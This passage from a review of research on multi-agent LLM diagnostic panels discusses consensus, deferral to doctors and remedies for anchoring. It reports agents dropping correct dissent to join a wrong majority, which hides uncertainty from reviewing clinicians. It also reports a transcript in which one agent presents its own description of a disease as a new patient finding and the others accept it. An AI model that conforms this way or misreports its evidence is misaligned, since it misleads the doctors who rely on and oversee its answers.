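| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 67.8 → 57.3 |
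| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 66.9 → 57.2 |

Consultation made the agents unanimous more often but their unanimous answers less accurate. The pattern was the same on the Vietnamese questions, where the AUROC fell from 62–65 to 54–56.

This loss would matter to a clinic deciding which answers doctors should check. Suppose it runs the Qwen panel on 1,000 questions like those in MedQA, and its doctors can review only 200 answers. If it picks the 200 using the votes cast before consultation, about 82 of the 800 answers accepted without review will be wrong. If it uses the votes cast afterwards, about 124 will be wrong, hardly better than the 134 expected from choosing at random.

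Discussion did not make the panel more accurate. On MedQA, its final answers were within one percentage point of a simple vote over the three initial analyses. A majority vote over five samples from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than the panel and used fewer tokens. Low agreement among those five samples was also the study's best warning of a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 74 to 78 on MedQA. The researchers sampled them at a higher randomness setting, which may account for some of that advantage.

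### How the warning disappears

The table shows 100 invented cases for a panel of three. In these cases, every dissenting agent joins the majority during discussion, so the panel's answers never change.

| Invented cases | Votes before discussion | Votes after discussion | Panel's answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3–0 | 3–0 | Right |
| 15 | 2–1 | 3–0 | Right |
| 15 | 2–1 | 3–0 | Wrong |
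| 10 | 3–0 | 3–0 | Wrong |

The panel is right in 75 of 100 cases both before and after the discussion. Before the discussion, a clinic that accepts only unanimous answers accepts 70, of which 10 are wrong, and doctors review the other 30, of which 15 are wrong. After the discussion, every answer is unanimous, so the clinic accepts all 100, including the 25 wrong ones. The AUROC of agreement as a predictor of correctness falls from 70 to 50, but a study that reported only accuracy would find no change.

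Agreement needn't have this effect. Suppose the lone dissenter is right in the 15 cases where the majority is wrong, and only mistaken dissenters change their votes. The votes then become unanimous in the 15 cases where the majority is right and stay split in the 15 where it is wrong. Accuracy stays at 75%, but the AUROC rises to 80.

The agents in the experiment behaved more like those in the table. A lone dissenter with the right answer adopted the majority's wrong one 59% to 72% of the time, and a dissenter with a wrong answer switched 63% to 78% of the time. To test whether these similar rates explained the loss, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second vote on the questions that had split two to one. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was between 54 and 57, as in the real runs. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between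 61 and 68, close to its value before consultation.

When the Qwen panel split two to one on MedQA, the majority was right about 60% of the time and the dissenter about 28%, so a dissenter usually improved its odds by switching. But after the switch, a doctor who sees only the final vote can't tell that the agents had disagreed and that the case was doubtful. On MedQA, unanimous answers after consultation were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had begun two to one.

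### Different models, full analyses and more rounds

A panel of three different models should make fewer shared mistakes than three copies of one model, and before consultation it did. On the Vietnamese questions, the mixed panel was unanimous only 39.6% of the time, but those answers were right 86.3% of the time, compared with 79.8% for three copies of Qwen. Consultation removed this advantage. Unanimity rose to 78.9%, but the accuracy of unanimous answers fell to 73.5% and the AUROC fell from 68.1 to 57.4. Most of the new agreement came from the smallest model adopting the larger models' answers. This made the smallest model more accurate, but the panel's final answers were only 0.9 points more accurate than Qwen's first votes.

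The short report wasn't the cause either. When the researchers dropped it and let the agents read one another's full analyses, the AUROC still fell, from 63.3 to 55.3.

The experiment used one round of discussion, exam questions with four options, and open models far smaller than the best current systems. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found a similar loss in a system that runs for up to eight rounds. It samples eight answers to a medical question, looks up documents when they disagree, and tries again until all eight match. On MedQA, agreement in the first round predicted errors with an AUROC of 68, while agreement at the end scored 51. Some of this follows from the design, because the system stops once its answers are unanimous and its prompt asks for answers that reduce disagreement. The number of rounds still helped predict errors, since answers that were unanimous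 at once were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for those that took four rounds.

Even immediate agreement can be wrong. That 13.4% amounts to 100 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the immediately unanimous answers were wrong. Voting can't detect these errors, so Wang and colleagues retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Across three question sets, this overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. This difference can help in choosing which cases to defer, but roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers remained.

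### When to consult

Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to record the votes cast before any exchange and to base deferral on those. They would also limit consultation to questions on which independent samples disagree, a rule similar to the one in ConfAgents. They tested two versions:

- In the first, the panel stops if its three initial analyses agree and otherwise completes the consultation. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure, and the average number of calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.
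- In the second, one model answers five times, and the panel meets only if fewer than four answers match. On MedQA, this sent 5% to 29% of questions to the panel and was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting on every question.

The second version was still no more accurate on MedQA than the five-sample vote without a panel. On the Vietnamese questions, it clearly beat the vote only for the smallest model, by two points. The evidence therefore supports skipping the consultation almost entirely for exam questions. Staged cases might be different, because agents who disagree could order a test to settle the matter, but the experiment didn't include them.

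### The chair's instructions

Most panels leave the final decision to one agent, and designers usually treat the prompt describing that agent as a minor detail. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how much this prompt matters. The study simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents and gave it 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn bones and discs in the neck press on the spinal cord.

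Five agents (a resident, a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation doctor) reported on each case and its risks. The researchers generated these statements once per case and reused them word for word in every run, so the evidence stayed the same. The deputy and the rehabilitation doctor then discussed the case, and the chair decided. Only the prompts of the chair and deputy changed. One chair had no particular style, the consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, the autocratic chair had to decide quickly and reject objections, and the avoidant chair had to dwell on risks and seek more evidence. Each version handled every case three times.

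| Chair | Decided to operate now | Planned surgery now or later | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

Nearly every chair eventually planned surgery, so the prompt mainly changed whether the patient had the operation at once or after more tests. That choice can matter to a patient whose symptoms may have another cause. The autocratic chair ordered an average of 0.7 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair with no set style. It also ignored 72% of the warning signs the neurologist had raised, while the chair with no set style ignored 50%.

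The autocratic and avoidant chairs look much more reliable if reliability means giving the same answer twice, but the last column shows why. The autocratic chair chose to operate in 56 of 60 runs. If it had chosen at random in that proportion, without reading the cases, three runs would still all agree about 81% of the time (56/60 cubed), compared with the 85% observed. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.31 for the chair with no set style, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one.

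"Biased" here means a shift away from the decisions of the chair with no set style. The study had no agreed right answers, so it can't show which chair chose the best treatments. In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, a compressed spinal cord in the neck, and signs of excess fluid inside the brain. The chair with no set style reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but he kept getting worse, and a year later they put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The first chair's inconsistency was a better indication that the case was uncertain.

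The prompts partly told the chairs what to decide, as in Hassan and colleagues' study of a biased doctor. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set that described only personality, such as anxiety about blame, and didn't mention tests or treatment. With these prompts, the autocratic chair operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. Personality alone had more than half the effect of explicit rules, though it didn't make the autocratic chair ignore more warning signs or drop its backup plans. On ten of the cases, changing the model that played the chair and deputy had less effect than changing the personality.

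The sample was only twenty case summaries from one area of surgery, and the deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effect cannot be attributed to the chair's prompt alone. Still, a developer who chose the most consistent of these four chairs would pick the avoidant one, which recommended more tests for almost every patient. The wording of the chair's prompt may matter in other panels too, since most of them also leave the final decision to one agent.

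*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over health records, reports the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt separately from the share on which every attempt gives the same wrong verdict. A biased chair can raise total agreement by adding to either share, so total agreement alone doesn't measure reliability. Separating the two requires known answers, however, so a clinic can't do it for a new patient.

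### Where consistency across runs does work

Other researchers have found consistency useful for predicting errors. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a single doctor agent that questions a simulated patient and orders tests. They ran it five times on each of 551 cases drawn from hospital records. The similarity of the five diagnoses predicted errors with an AUROC of 86, compared with 75 for the probability the model assigned to its own words.

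When the clinic accepted only cases with high consistency, the agent handled 272 and made three errors. Doctors would have reviewed the other 279, of which the agent got 49 wrong. Consistency also fell when the researchers withheld the patient's initial history, which lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 70.2%. The model's stated certainty and word probabilities changed much less.

These results fit the loss of signal in panels. None of the five runs had access to the others' output, so each is a separate attempt, like a vote cast before consultation. The agent was also choosing among many possible diseases, where a general leaning towards one option would produce less agreement than it does when the main choice is whether to operate now or wait.

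The signal was weaker on VivaBench, a set of difficult published cases from many specialties, where the AUROC was 72. The strictest useful setting accepted only 32% of cases, and about one in ten of those was still wrong. Some of these errors were disputes over the reference answer, but others were mistakes the agent repeated across runs. In one patient with too much calcium in the blood, the agent kept diagnosing multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Zhang and colleagues describe such failures as anchoring on a familiar story and underweighting the evidence that would have ruled it out. A bias that acts the same way in every run makes the runs agree, so checking for consistency can't detect it. Adding a critic agent didn't improve accuracy overall (87.1% with it, 88.4% without).

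In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same limits with a much smaller model. The half of the 551 hospital cases with the most consistent diagnoses was 98.9% correct, but the equivalent half of VivaBench was only 63% correct. In three of five runs on a VivaBench case of tuberculosis in the brain, the model found the bacterium in the patient's spinal fluid but still diagnosed something else, a different disease each time. In the other two runs, it never ordered the test.

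Qiu and colleagues also proposed a check that needs only one work-up. The system hides the agent's diagnosis and reasoning, then asks the same model how well the collected findings alone would support a diagnosis, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't affect the check. On the hospital cases, the half of diagnoses accepted this way was also 98.9% correct, with about a fifth of the computing. The check did worse when key evidence was missing. In 181 patients with liver cancer, the accepted half was 98.9% correct with complete records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions, and 84.6% without any imaging. Several of the accepted errors recurred when the model was run five times, so repetition would not have caught them.

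*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes another agent whose confidence after a single work-up separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement over five runs did. A clinic may therefore be able to get a usable warning of a wrong diagnosis from one run, without repeated runs or a discussion. Each of these systems still needs its cut-off set on local cases, because one that works for one model or group of patients may not work for another.

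### Showing doctors the debate

When a doubtful case is deferred to a doctor, a long transcript of the agents' discussion may not help much. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, had eight clinicians try a panel of agents for rare diseases and then interviewed them. All eight had trouble following what each agent had concluded and why, and seven found it hard to see where the agents disagreed. One said that disagreement is obvious in a real meeting because it interrupts the conversation.

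The researchers then built MDTRoom, a screen with three linked parts. The first displays the patient's data and marks which agents relied on each finding. The second arranges the agents' opinions by round and shows which agents changed theirs. The third lists conflicts as active or resolved. The user can send a correction to one agent without restarting the discussion.

Twelve participants each worked through one case with MDTRoom and another with a plain transcript from the same kind of panel. On a seven-point scale, they rated MDTRoom higher for helping them follow how opinions changed (6.2 against 3.8), see why conflicts arose (5.6 against 3.3) and correct a particular agent (5.8 against 3.7). They also found it less mentally demanding. Their confidence in the diagnosis barely differed (5.7 against 5.4).

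Their behaviour is more informative than their ratings. Nine described starting with the highlighted findings and judging these before reading the agents' interpretations, the reverse of what they did with the transcript. Six used the flagged conflicts to decide where their own knowledge was needed. Seven arrived with a diagnosis in mind and looked up the agents who agreed or disagreed with it, which could help them test their idea or only confirm it. Four began with the final consensus and traced back who had switched and when. One said of a doctor who suddenly changes position, "I really want to know why."

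That backward search recovers the information that the final vote loses. But the screen discourages it by moving a conflict to the resolved list once the agents converge, partly to spare clinicians a second review. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, unanimous answers were least reliable when the agents had initially split. A label such as "split two to one at first" would be a better guide than "resolved".

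Kuai and colleagues don't report whether participants reached the right diagnosis more often with MDTRoom. Most of the twelve participants were early in their careers, but all already knew the two diseases, so they may have been better able to spot a mistake than a doctor meeting a rare disease for the first time. A proper test would include cases where the panel agrees on a wrong answer and would count how often doctors reject it. Doctors may find this difficult. In a randomised trial cited by Wang and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had trained in the use of AI.

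## Attempts to make panels reconsider

Sending a doubtful case to a doctor doesn't improve the panel's own answer. Several groups have tried to improve that answer by changing how agents look for and argue about evidence. Some add an agent whose job is to object. Others make specialists test how much each finding matters, divide the search for evidence among the agents, or build the panel from different companies' models. Each approach has raised accuracy in at least one test. These gains alone don't show that the agents anchor less, because longer prompts, extra attempts or a better final step can also raise accuracy.

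### An agent that breaks the silence

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed that panels often reach an answer with hardly any discussion. They call it silent agreement when agents converge early without weighing the alternatives. In their tests on teams of specialists, they counted a case as silent if no agent responded during the discussion. In one example, the agents raised no objections even though they had picked different options beforehand.

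On the hard questions in MedAgentsBench, MedAgents was silent on 64% of the MedQA questions and 89% of the PubMedQA questions, and MDAgents was silent on 61% of each. These rates matter only if silent answers are wrong more often than others, which would give them a larger share of the errors than of all answers. For MedAgents on MedQA, silent answers made up 64.0% of all answers and 61.9% of the errors, so they were no more likely to be wrong. For MDAgents, the shares were 61.0% and 68.1%, so its silent answers were somewhat less reliable. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between silence and error for both systems, which is hard to reconcile with the MedAgents figures on MedQA.

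Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, which takes its name from the idea that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving. A moderator first rates the difficulty of the question, as in MDAgents, and the rating determines how freely the agent can intervene:

- On a basic question, the moderator answers alone, and the Catfish Agent comments only if it finds a flaw in the reasoning.
- On an intermediate question, the agent joins a team of specialists in a role that the moderator assigns. It reads every turn and objects to weak arguments and missing alternatives.
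- On an advanced question, several teams work one after another. The agent chooses its own role and moves between teams, whose members have to answer its challenges.

The agent also adjusts its tone. It asks a gentle question when the others start to converge on weak evidence, presses harder when a conclusion lacks support, and challenges the group outright when everyone agrees quickly and uncritically. On intermediate questions, the discussion ends when two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement or when the rounds run out. A language model has to judge whether quick agreement is uncritical or simply correct, which is difficult because an easy diagnosis that everyone gets right at once can look much like a hasty one.

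With GPT-4o in every role, the Catfish panel answered 50% of the hard MedQA questions correctly, compared with 43% for MedAgents, 36% for MDAgents and 37% for a majority vote over samples. Across nine sets of questions and two models, the panel scored higher than the majority vote in 14 of 18 comparisons. The other methods' scores came from the benchmark's published results, so the computing budgets were not matched, and all the cases were static.

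As in the ConfAgents tests, the choice of hard questions favours any method that changes answers. GPT-4o alone scored 9% on the hard PubMedQA questions, where random guessing among yes, no and maybe would score about 33%. The Catfish panel moved away from the wrong answers, but its scores of 34% to 37%, depending on the model, were only slightly better than guessing.

It is harder to tell how often the agent makes right answers wrong, because accuracy totals combine the answers it corrects with the ones it spoils. On MedQA, the panel scored 36% without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. Out of 100 questions, that could mean 14 corrected answers and none spoiled, or 24 corrected and 10 spoiled. If the agent corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates on ordinary questions, where the panel starts with 80 of 100 right, accuracy would rise to about 84% in the first case.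 In the second, the agent would correct about eight answers and spoil about 22, and accuracy would fall to about 65%.

Accuracy was 39% when the agent advised only the moderator, 44% when it joined only the team, and 45% when it did both in a neutral tone. Adjusting the tone added five more points. The number of questions the moderator rated as intermediate ranged from 30 to 43 across these versions, so differences of a few points could easily come from the routing.

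In one published success, a pregnant woman had a suspected clot in the lung. The moderator chose a CT scan, the Catfish Agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus, and the moderator switched to a different kind of scan, which was the right answer. The moderator had already listed the pregnancy among its key clues, so the objection made it reconsider a fact it had already identified. That is useful if the objection is a good one. But Manoranjan and colleagues found that mild doubt with no content changed most leading diagnoses, so some corrections may have little to do with what the objector said. The same doubt applies to Ke and colleagues' study, which used a devil's advocate.

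### Changing one finding at a time

An objection is easier to judge if it comes with evidence. Dr. Challenger in Microsoft's panel can propose a test, but a static case has no more results to give. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, get around this by editing the case. Medical teachers do something similar when they ask students how a diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent. The procedure has four steps:

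1. One agent reads the case and picks up to five specialists. Another lists the three most likely diagnoses.
2. For each diagnosis, a specialist picks out a group of findings that support it and writes an edited copy of the case. It can reverse, delete, replace, weaken or strengthen those findings, or occasionally add one. The rest of the text stays the same.
3. The model diagnoses the edited copy, and the system compares its confidence before and after the edit.
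4. The specialists discuss the original case with the most informative edits in front of them, and make new edits in later rounds.

The score for an edit is the counterfactual probability gap, |P(d | original case) − P(d′ | edited case)|, where d is the model's diagnosis for the original case and d′ is its diagnosis for the edited copy. A large gap is meant to show that the findings were important to the diagnosis.

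In the published example, a man's lungs filled with fluid after a brain haemorrhage. The correct diagnosis was neurogenic pulmonary oedema, in which the brain injury causes the fluid. The model began with that diagnosis at a probability of 0.707. In one edit, a specialist changed the frothy secretions, the crackling breath sounds and the cloudy areas on the X-ray, and the model's diagnosis became rejection of a heart transplant, at a probability of 0.000. Because the difference was 0.707, the panel treated those findings as important.

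The score can be misleading because the two probabilities in the formula can belong to different diseases. If the model gives disease A a probability of 80% before the edit and disease B a probability of 80% after it, the gap is zero even though the diagnosis changed. When selecting edits, the system partly corrects for this by also measuring how different the two diagnoses are, but the specialists can still misread the score. In the same example, one edit changed the diagnosis from acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, to fluid caused by heart failure. Because the gap was small, a specialist treated the findings as weak evidence.

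A finding can also support two diagnoses equally. Frothy secretions and a cloudy X-ray occur in both ARDS and neurogenic oedema, so removing them lowers confidence in both without helping to choose between them. The pulmonologist and the radiologist both started with ARDS. The pulmonologist later switched to the correct diagnosis because of the brain haemorrhage, which the neurosurgeon had stressed from the start and which none of the edits in the published excerpt had changed. Ordinary discussion seems to have influenced the pulmonologist more than the edits did.

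The panel reaches consensus when at least 75% of its specialists name the same diagnosis, which means all three in a panel of three, three of four, or four of five. Here only two of the three specialists agreed, so a judge decided and picked the correct diagnosis. The judge must choose from the three candidates listed before the discussion begins, so if the correct disease is missing from that list, no edit or argument can add it.

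You and colleagues tested the method on three sets of static cases: hospital patients with four common abdominal diseases, published case reports, and emergency-department notes. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the three sets for five of the seven models they used.

| Model | Best single-answer prompt | Vote of three samples | Best discussion panel | Counterfactual panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
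| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4 | 27.1 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 36.5 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.0 | 50.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |

The counterfactual panel ranked first with every model, a more consistent result than most panels achieve. But each set had only 50 to 100 cases, and the lead over the best discussion panel was statistically significant only for MedGemma. The methods also used different amounts of computing. The vote used three samples, while the panel writes a complete copy of the case for every edit and then diagnoses each copy.

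The researchers credit the edits with most of the gain. When they removed the edits from the Llama panel, its accuracy on 30 of the published case reports fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six cases. But the complete panel scored only 22.7% on the full set of 100 reports, so the 30 cases were evidently not typical and are weak support for calling the edits the critical component.

Another check raises doubts about using the method with stronger models. If the specialists pick out the right findings, most edits should make the model less confident in its diagnosis. Among edits that left the diagnosis unchanged, confidence fell 79% to 90% of the time with Llama. With DeepSeek-R1, it fell 78% of the time on the abdominal cases but only 50% of the time on the published reports, which is no better than chance. The researchers could read Llama's probabilities from its output, but DeepSeek-R1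 and GPT-5 mini had to state their own, and these stated numbers may be too unreliable for the method.

With Llama, You and colleagues found that specialists changed more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. DeepSeek-R1's specialists changed their diagnoses less often, in about 7% to 8% of cases on two of the three sets.

It also includes a small attempt to measure anchoring. Two doctors read 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the panel and one from a single prompt, and marked errors that the researchers class as related to anchoring. The panel's explanations had nine such errors (four omissions, one needless investigation and four wrong causes) and the single prompt's had ten (three omissions and seven wrong causes), so there is no sign that the panel anchored less. The doctors preferred the panel's explanations in two-thirds of their judgments, although they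 agreed with each other on only half of the pairs.

### Dividing the search for evidence

Edited cases and objections give a panel no new information about the patient. In a staged case, agents can look for different information, which is how a hospital team comes to know more than any one member.

*MeDxAgent* tests a division of labour on 4,421 staged cases. It starts from a version of GPT-4o with improved questioning and adds four components, first one at a time and then together. Each consultation ends after 20 questions, or earlier if a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence.

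| Version | Accuracy | Share of the question budget left unused |
|---|---|---|
| Improved questioning only | 52.8% | 19.9% |
| With a summariser | 54.9% | 4.2% |
| With ten doctors and a selector | 51.1% | 23.3% |
| With a database linking symptoms to diseases | 51.7% | 17.6% |
| With an agent that lists missing evidence | 50.6% | 4.8% |
| With all four | 57.4% | 4.2% |

Only the summariser, which rewrites the conversation as a short clinical note, helped when added on its own. The developers attribute the ten doctors' failure to early stopping. When several doctors repeat the same diagnosis, the selector becomes more confident, although they have all read the same conversation. It in effect counts one presentation several times, and here this ended the search for evidence early.

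They also attribute the database version's loss to stopping early, but that version used slightly more of its questions than the version it extended, so stopping early can't be the cause. Stopping early also isn't always harmful. In an earlier version, accuracy was 51.6% without the confidence rule and 51.7% with it.

The agent that lists missing evidence failed for a different reason. Its questions drew fewer "I don't know" replies from the simulated patient, but accuracy fell. According to the developers, it tended to ask for facts that would confirm the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the system collected more detail about the wrong disease.

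In the full system, however, removing any one of the four components lowered the score by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The developers suggest that a wider range of candidate diagnoses kept the evidence agent from fixing on one, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Removing the summariser lowered the score most, and a single model could use a summariser just as well.

The developers did not give the baseline as much computing as the full system. From the tenth question on, the full system makes more than a dozen model calls per turn, compared with two for the baseline, and there was no control in which the baseline interviewed the patient several times. The gains were smaller with newer models, at 2.3 points for Grok-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 988 published case reports in the collection, the full system did worse than the baseline, by 5.6 points with Grok-4.1 and 5.3 with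 DeepSeek-V3.2.

*MeDxAgent* includes the clearest test of anchoring among these remedies, though the test did not involve its panel of specialists. It varied when the questions began to focus on the leading diagnoses. Accuracy was 18 points lower when this focus began at the second turn instead of the tenth, but only 2.4 points lower when it began at the fifth. With the earliest start, the patient could not answer 68.7% of the questions, compared with 60.0% for the latest. An early guess evidently led the agent to ask about facts that the case didn't contain. The test shows how a first impression distorts questioning, but not whether the model gives a contrary finding its proper weight.

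Although the ten doctors have different specialties, they all read the same conversation and never talk to one another. *STAGE-Med* goes further by limiting what three of its agents may request. One can ask only about the patient's history, another can order only laboratory tests, and the third can order only imaging. These three form a council and share every finding and a current list of five diagnoses. A fourth agent can ask for anything but works alone, with its own findings and list.

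The 500 patients come from a Boston hospital's records. The agents start with the main complaint, age and sex, and an examiner supplies only results that doctors obtained on the first day. For any other test, it replies that nobody performed it. This avoids the invented results in Microsoft's benchmark, but it lets an agent infer which lines of inquiry the real doctors did not pursue.

At the end, the system merges the two lists. A diagnosis in position r on a list gets 1/(60 + r) points, and the system adds its points from both lists. A disease in fifth place on both lists gets 0.031, while one in first place on only one list gets 0.016. Agreement between the lists therefore counts for more than a high rank on one of them. This does little harm when the final answer is a list of five, but a hospital that wanted one diagnosis would often get one that both lists shared instead of a correct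 one that appeared on only one list.

The developers check each list for the patient's disease category and, separately, for the broader disease group. The accuracy in the table is the average of the two scores, which is a much more lenient measure than requiring a single correct diagnosis. Every system used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, six requests | 37.0% | 12,347 |
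| Chen and colleagues' discussion panel | 36.2% | 62,163 |
| Four unrestricted agents, six requests each | 38.3% | 49,193 |
| Three unrestricted agents, 24 requests each | 38.0% | 162,565 |
| STAGE-Med | 43.6% | 26,583 |

In the main comparison, *STAGE-Med* was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the discussion panel, a relative gain of 20%, and used 57% fewer tokens. But the panel was a weak baseline, since it scored slightly below one agent working alone. On the narrower disease category, *STAGE-Med* was right for 68 patients whom the panel got wrong, and wrong for 35 whom the panel got right.

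The unrestricted agents make a better comparison. The developers merged those agents' lists in the same way, so the combined result resembles a majority vote adapted to staged cases. Three such agents with 24 requests each used six times as many tokens as the new system and still scored 5.6 points lower, so the new system's lead over them can't come from extra computing.

However, the division of questions explains little of the gain. The council alone scored 38.4%, about the same as the unrestricted teams with more agents or more requests, and an agent that asked only about history scored 36.8%. The independent agent alone scored 34.5%. Accuracy reached 43.6% only when the system merged the council's list with the independent agent's. The gain seems to come from combining two investigations that took different paths, as it did when Microsoft merged several DxO panels.

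Keeping a separate record also protects the independent agent from the council's early ideas, much as hiding early notes protected the doctors in the simulated child's case. But it means that no agent sees all the evidence. If the council has a blood result and the independent agent has the scan that explains it, the system combines only their lists of diagnoses. Adding a final call that reads both sets of findings would show how much this limits the system.

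The developers argue that their design limits bias from early evidence. They illustrate this bias with a patient who had pancreatitis. An adapted version of MedAgents recruited a liver specialist after seeing a finding near the liver, and the discussion panel pursued a diagnosis of gut bleeding after an abnormal blood count. But the developers measured only final accuracy. The council updates its list of possible diagnoses after every finding, so they could have counted how often it kept a wrong leading diagnosis after contrary results.

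### Doctors from different companies

An agent can correct another agent's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Yuan and colleagues tested whether models from different companies make different enough mistakes for discussion to help. They removed the specialist roles from Chen and colleagues' design, so the agents differed only in their underlying models. Three doctor agents took turns proposing ranked lists of diagnoses, and a supervisor agent running on o4-mini steered them toward agreement. The table shows how often the first diagnosis on the final list was correct.

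| Cases | Best single model | Best panel from one company | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, 40 rare-disease patients | 30.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| HMS, 88 rare-disease patients | 47.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| LIRICAL, 370 rare-disease patients | 36.2% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| DiagnosisArena, 165 published cases | 32.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The mixed panel beat every single-company panel on all four sets, but often narrowly, and by only one case on DiagnosisArena. On LIRICAL, the largest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone named the correct disease first slightly more often than the mixed panel. The mixed panel did better on longer lists, including the correct disease in its top ten in 57.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the best single model.

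Mixing models helped most where their correct answers overlapped least. For the 40 MME patients, the published overlap figures imply that the o4-mini panel's lists of ten diagnoses included the right disease for 14 patients and the Claude panel's for 23. Only seven patients were in both groups, about what chance would produce if the panels' errors were independent. The same figures imply 19 for the Gemini panel, 18 of whom were also among Claude's 23, so models from two companies can miss nearly the same patients. On the HMS patients, all the models' correct answers overlapped heavily, and mixing them added little.

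Discussion within a company's panel also made different companies' results more alike on the MME patients. Working alone, Gemini and Claude both listed the right disease for the same 13 patients. After each had discussed the cases with copies of itself, this overlap rose to 18 patients.

Every panel had three doctors and followed the same procedure, and some single-company panels cost more to run than the mixed one, so the mixed panel's lead over them doesn't depend on a larger budget. But the comparisons don't show that the discussion was necessary, because none of them merged the three models' independent lists without it. Merging the lists would cost a small fraction as much and might well be as accurate, since Nguyen and colleagues found that consultation removed most of the advantage of their own mixed panel's unanimous votes.

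The supervisor makes a large difference too. On the MME patients, three o4-mini doctors scored 15.0% with an o4-mini supervisor and 32.5% with a Gemini supervisor. That 17.5-point gain is larger than the mixed panel's lead over the best single-company panel, which ranged from 5 to 15 points depending on the supervisor. The mixed panel's score varied less, staying between 40.0% and 42.5% whichever company's model supervised it. All the cases were static, and the study did not measure anchoring.

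Mixing models can also lead a panel to drop a correct diagnosis. One HMS patient had a kidney disease called focal segmental glomerulosclerosis. The o4-mini doctor ranked it first, as o4-mini did alone. The Gemini doctor moved it to sixth place in favour of metabolic explanations, and the Claude doctor left it out. The o4-mini doctor then dropped it too, and it was missing from the final list. A panel of three o4-mini doctors kept it in first place throughout.

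The researchers also publish a transcript of a successful discussion, which shows that a panel can agree for a bad reason. The opening message described a patient with a small jaw and related abnormalities, a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The Gemini doctor suggested cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disease that typically leaves gaps in the back of the ribs, and the others gradually moved it to the top of their lists. In the next round, the Gemini doctor welcomed "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a pivotal new finding. The only earlier mention of such gaps in the published transcript was the Gemini doctor's own description of the disease, not a report about the patient. The Claude doctor called the detail a game-changer, and the supervisor cited it when declaring a unanimous diagnosis, which was correct.
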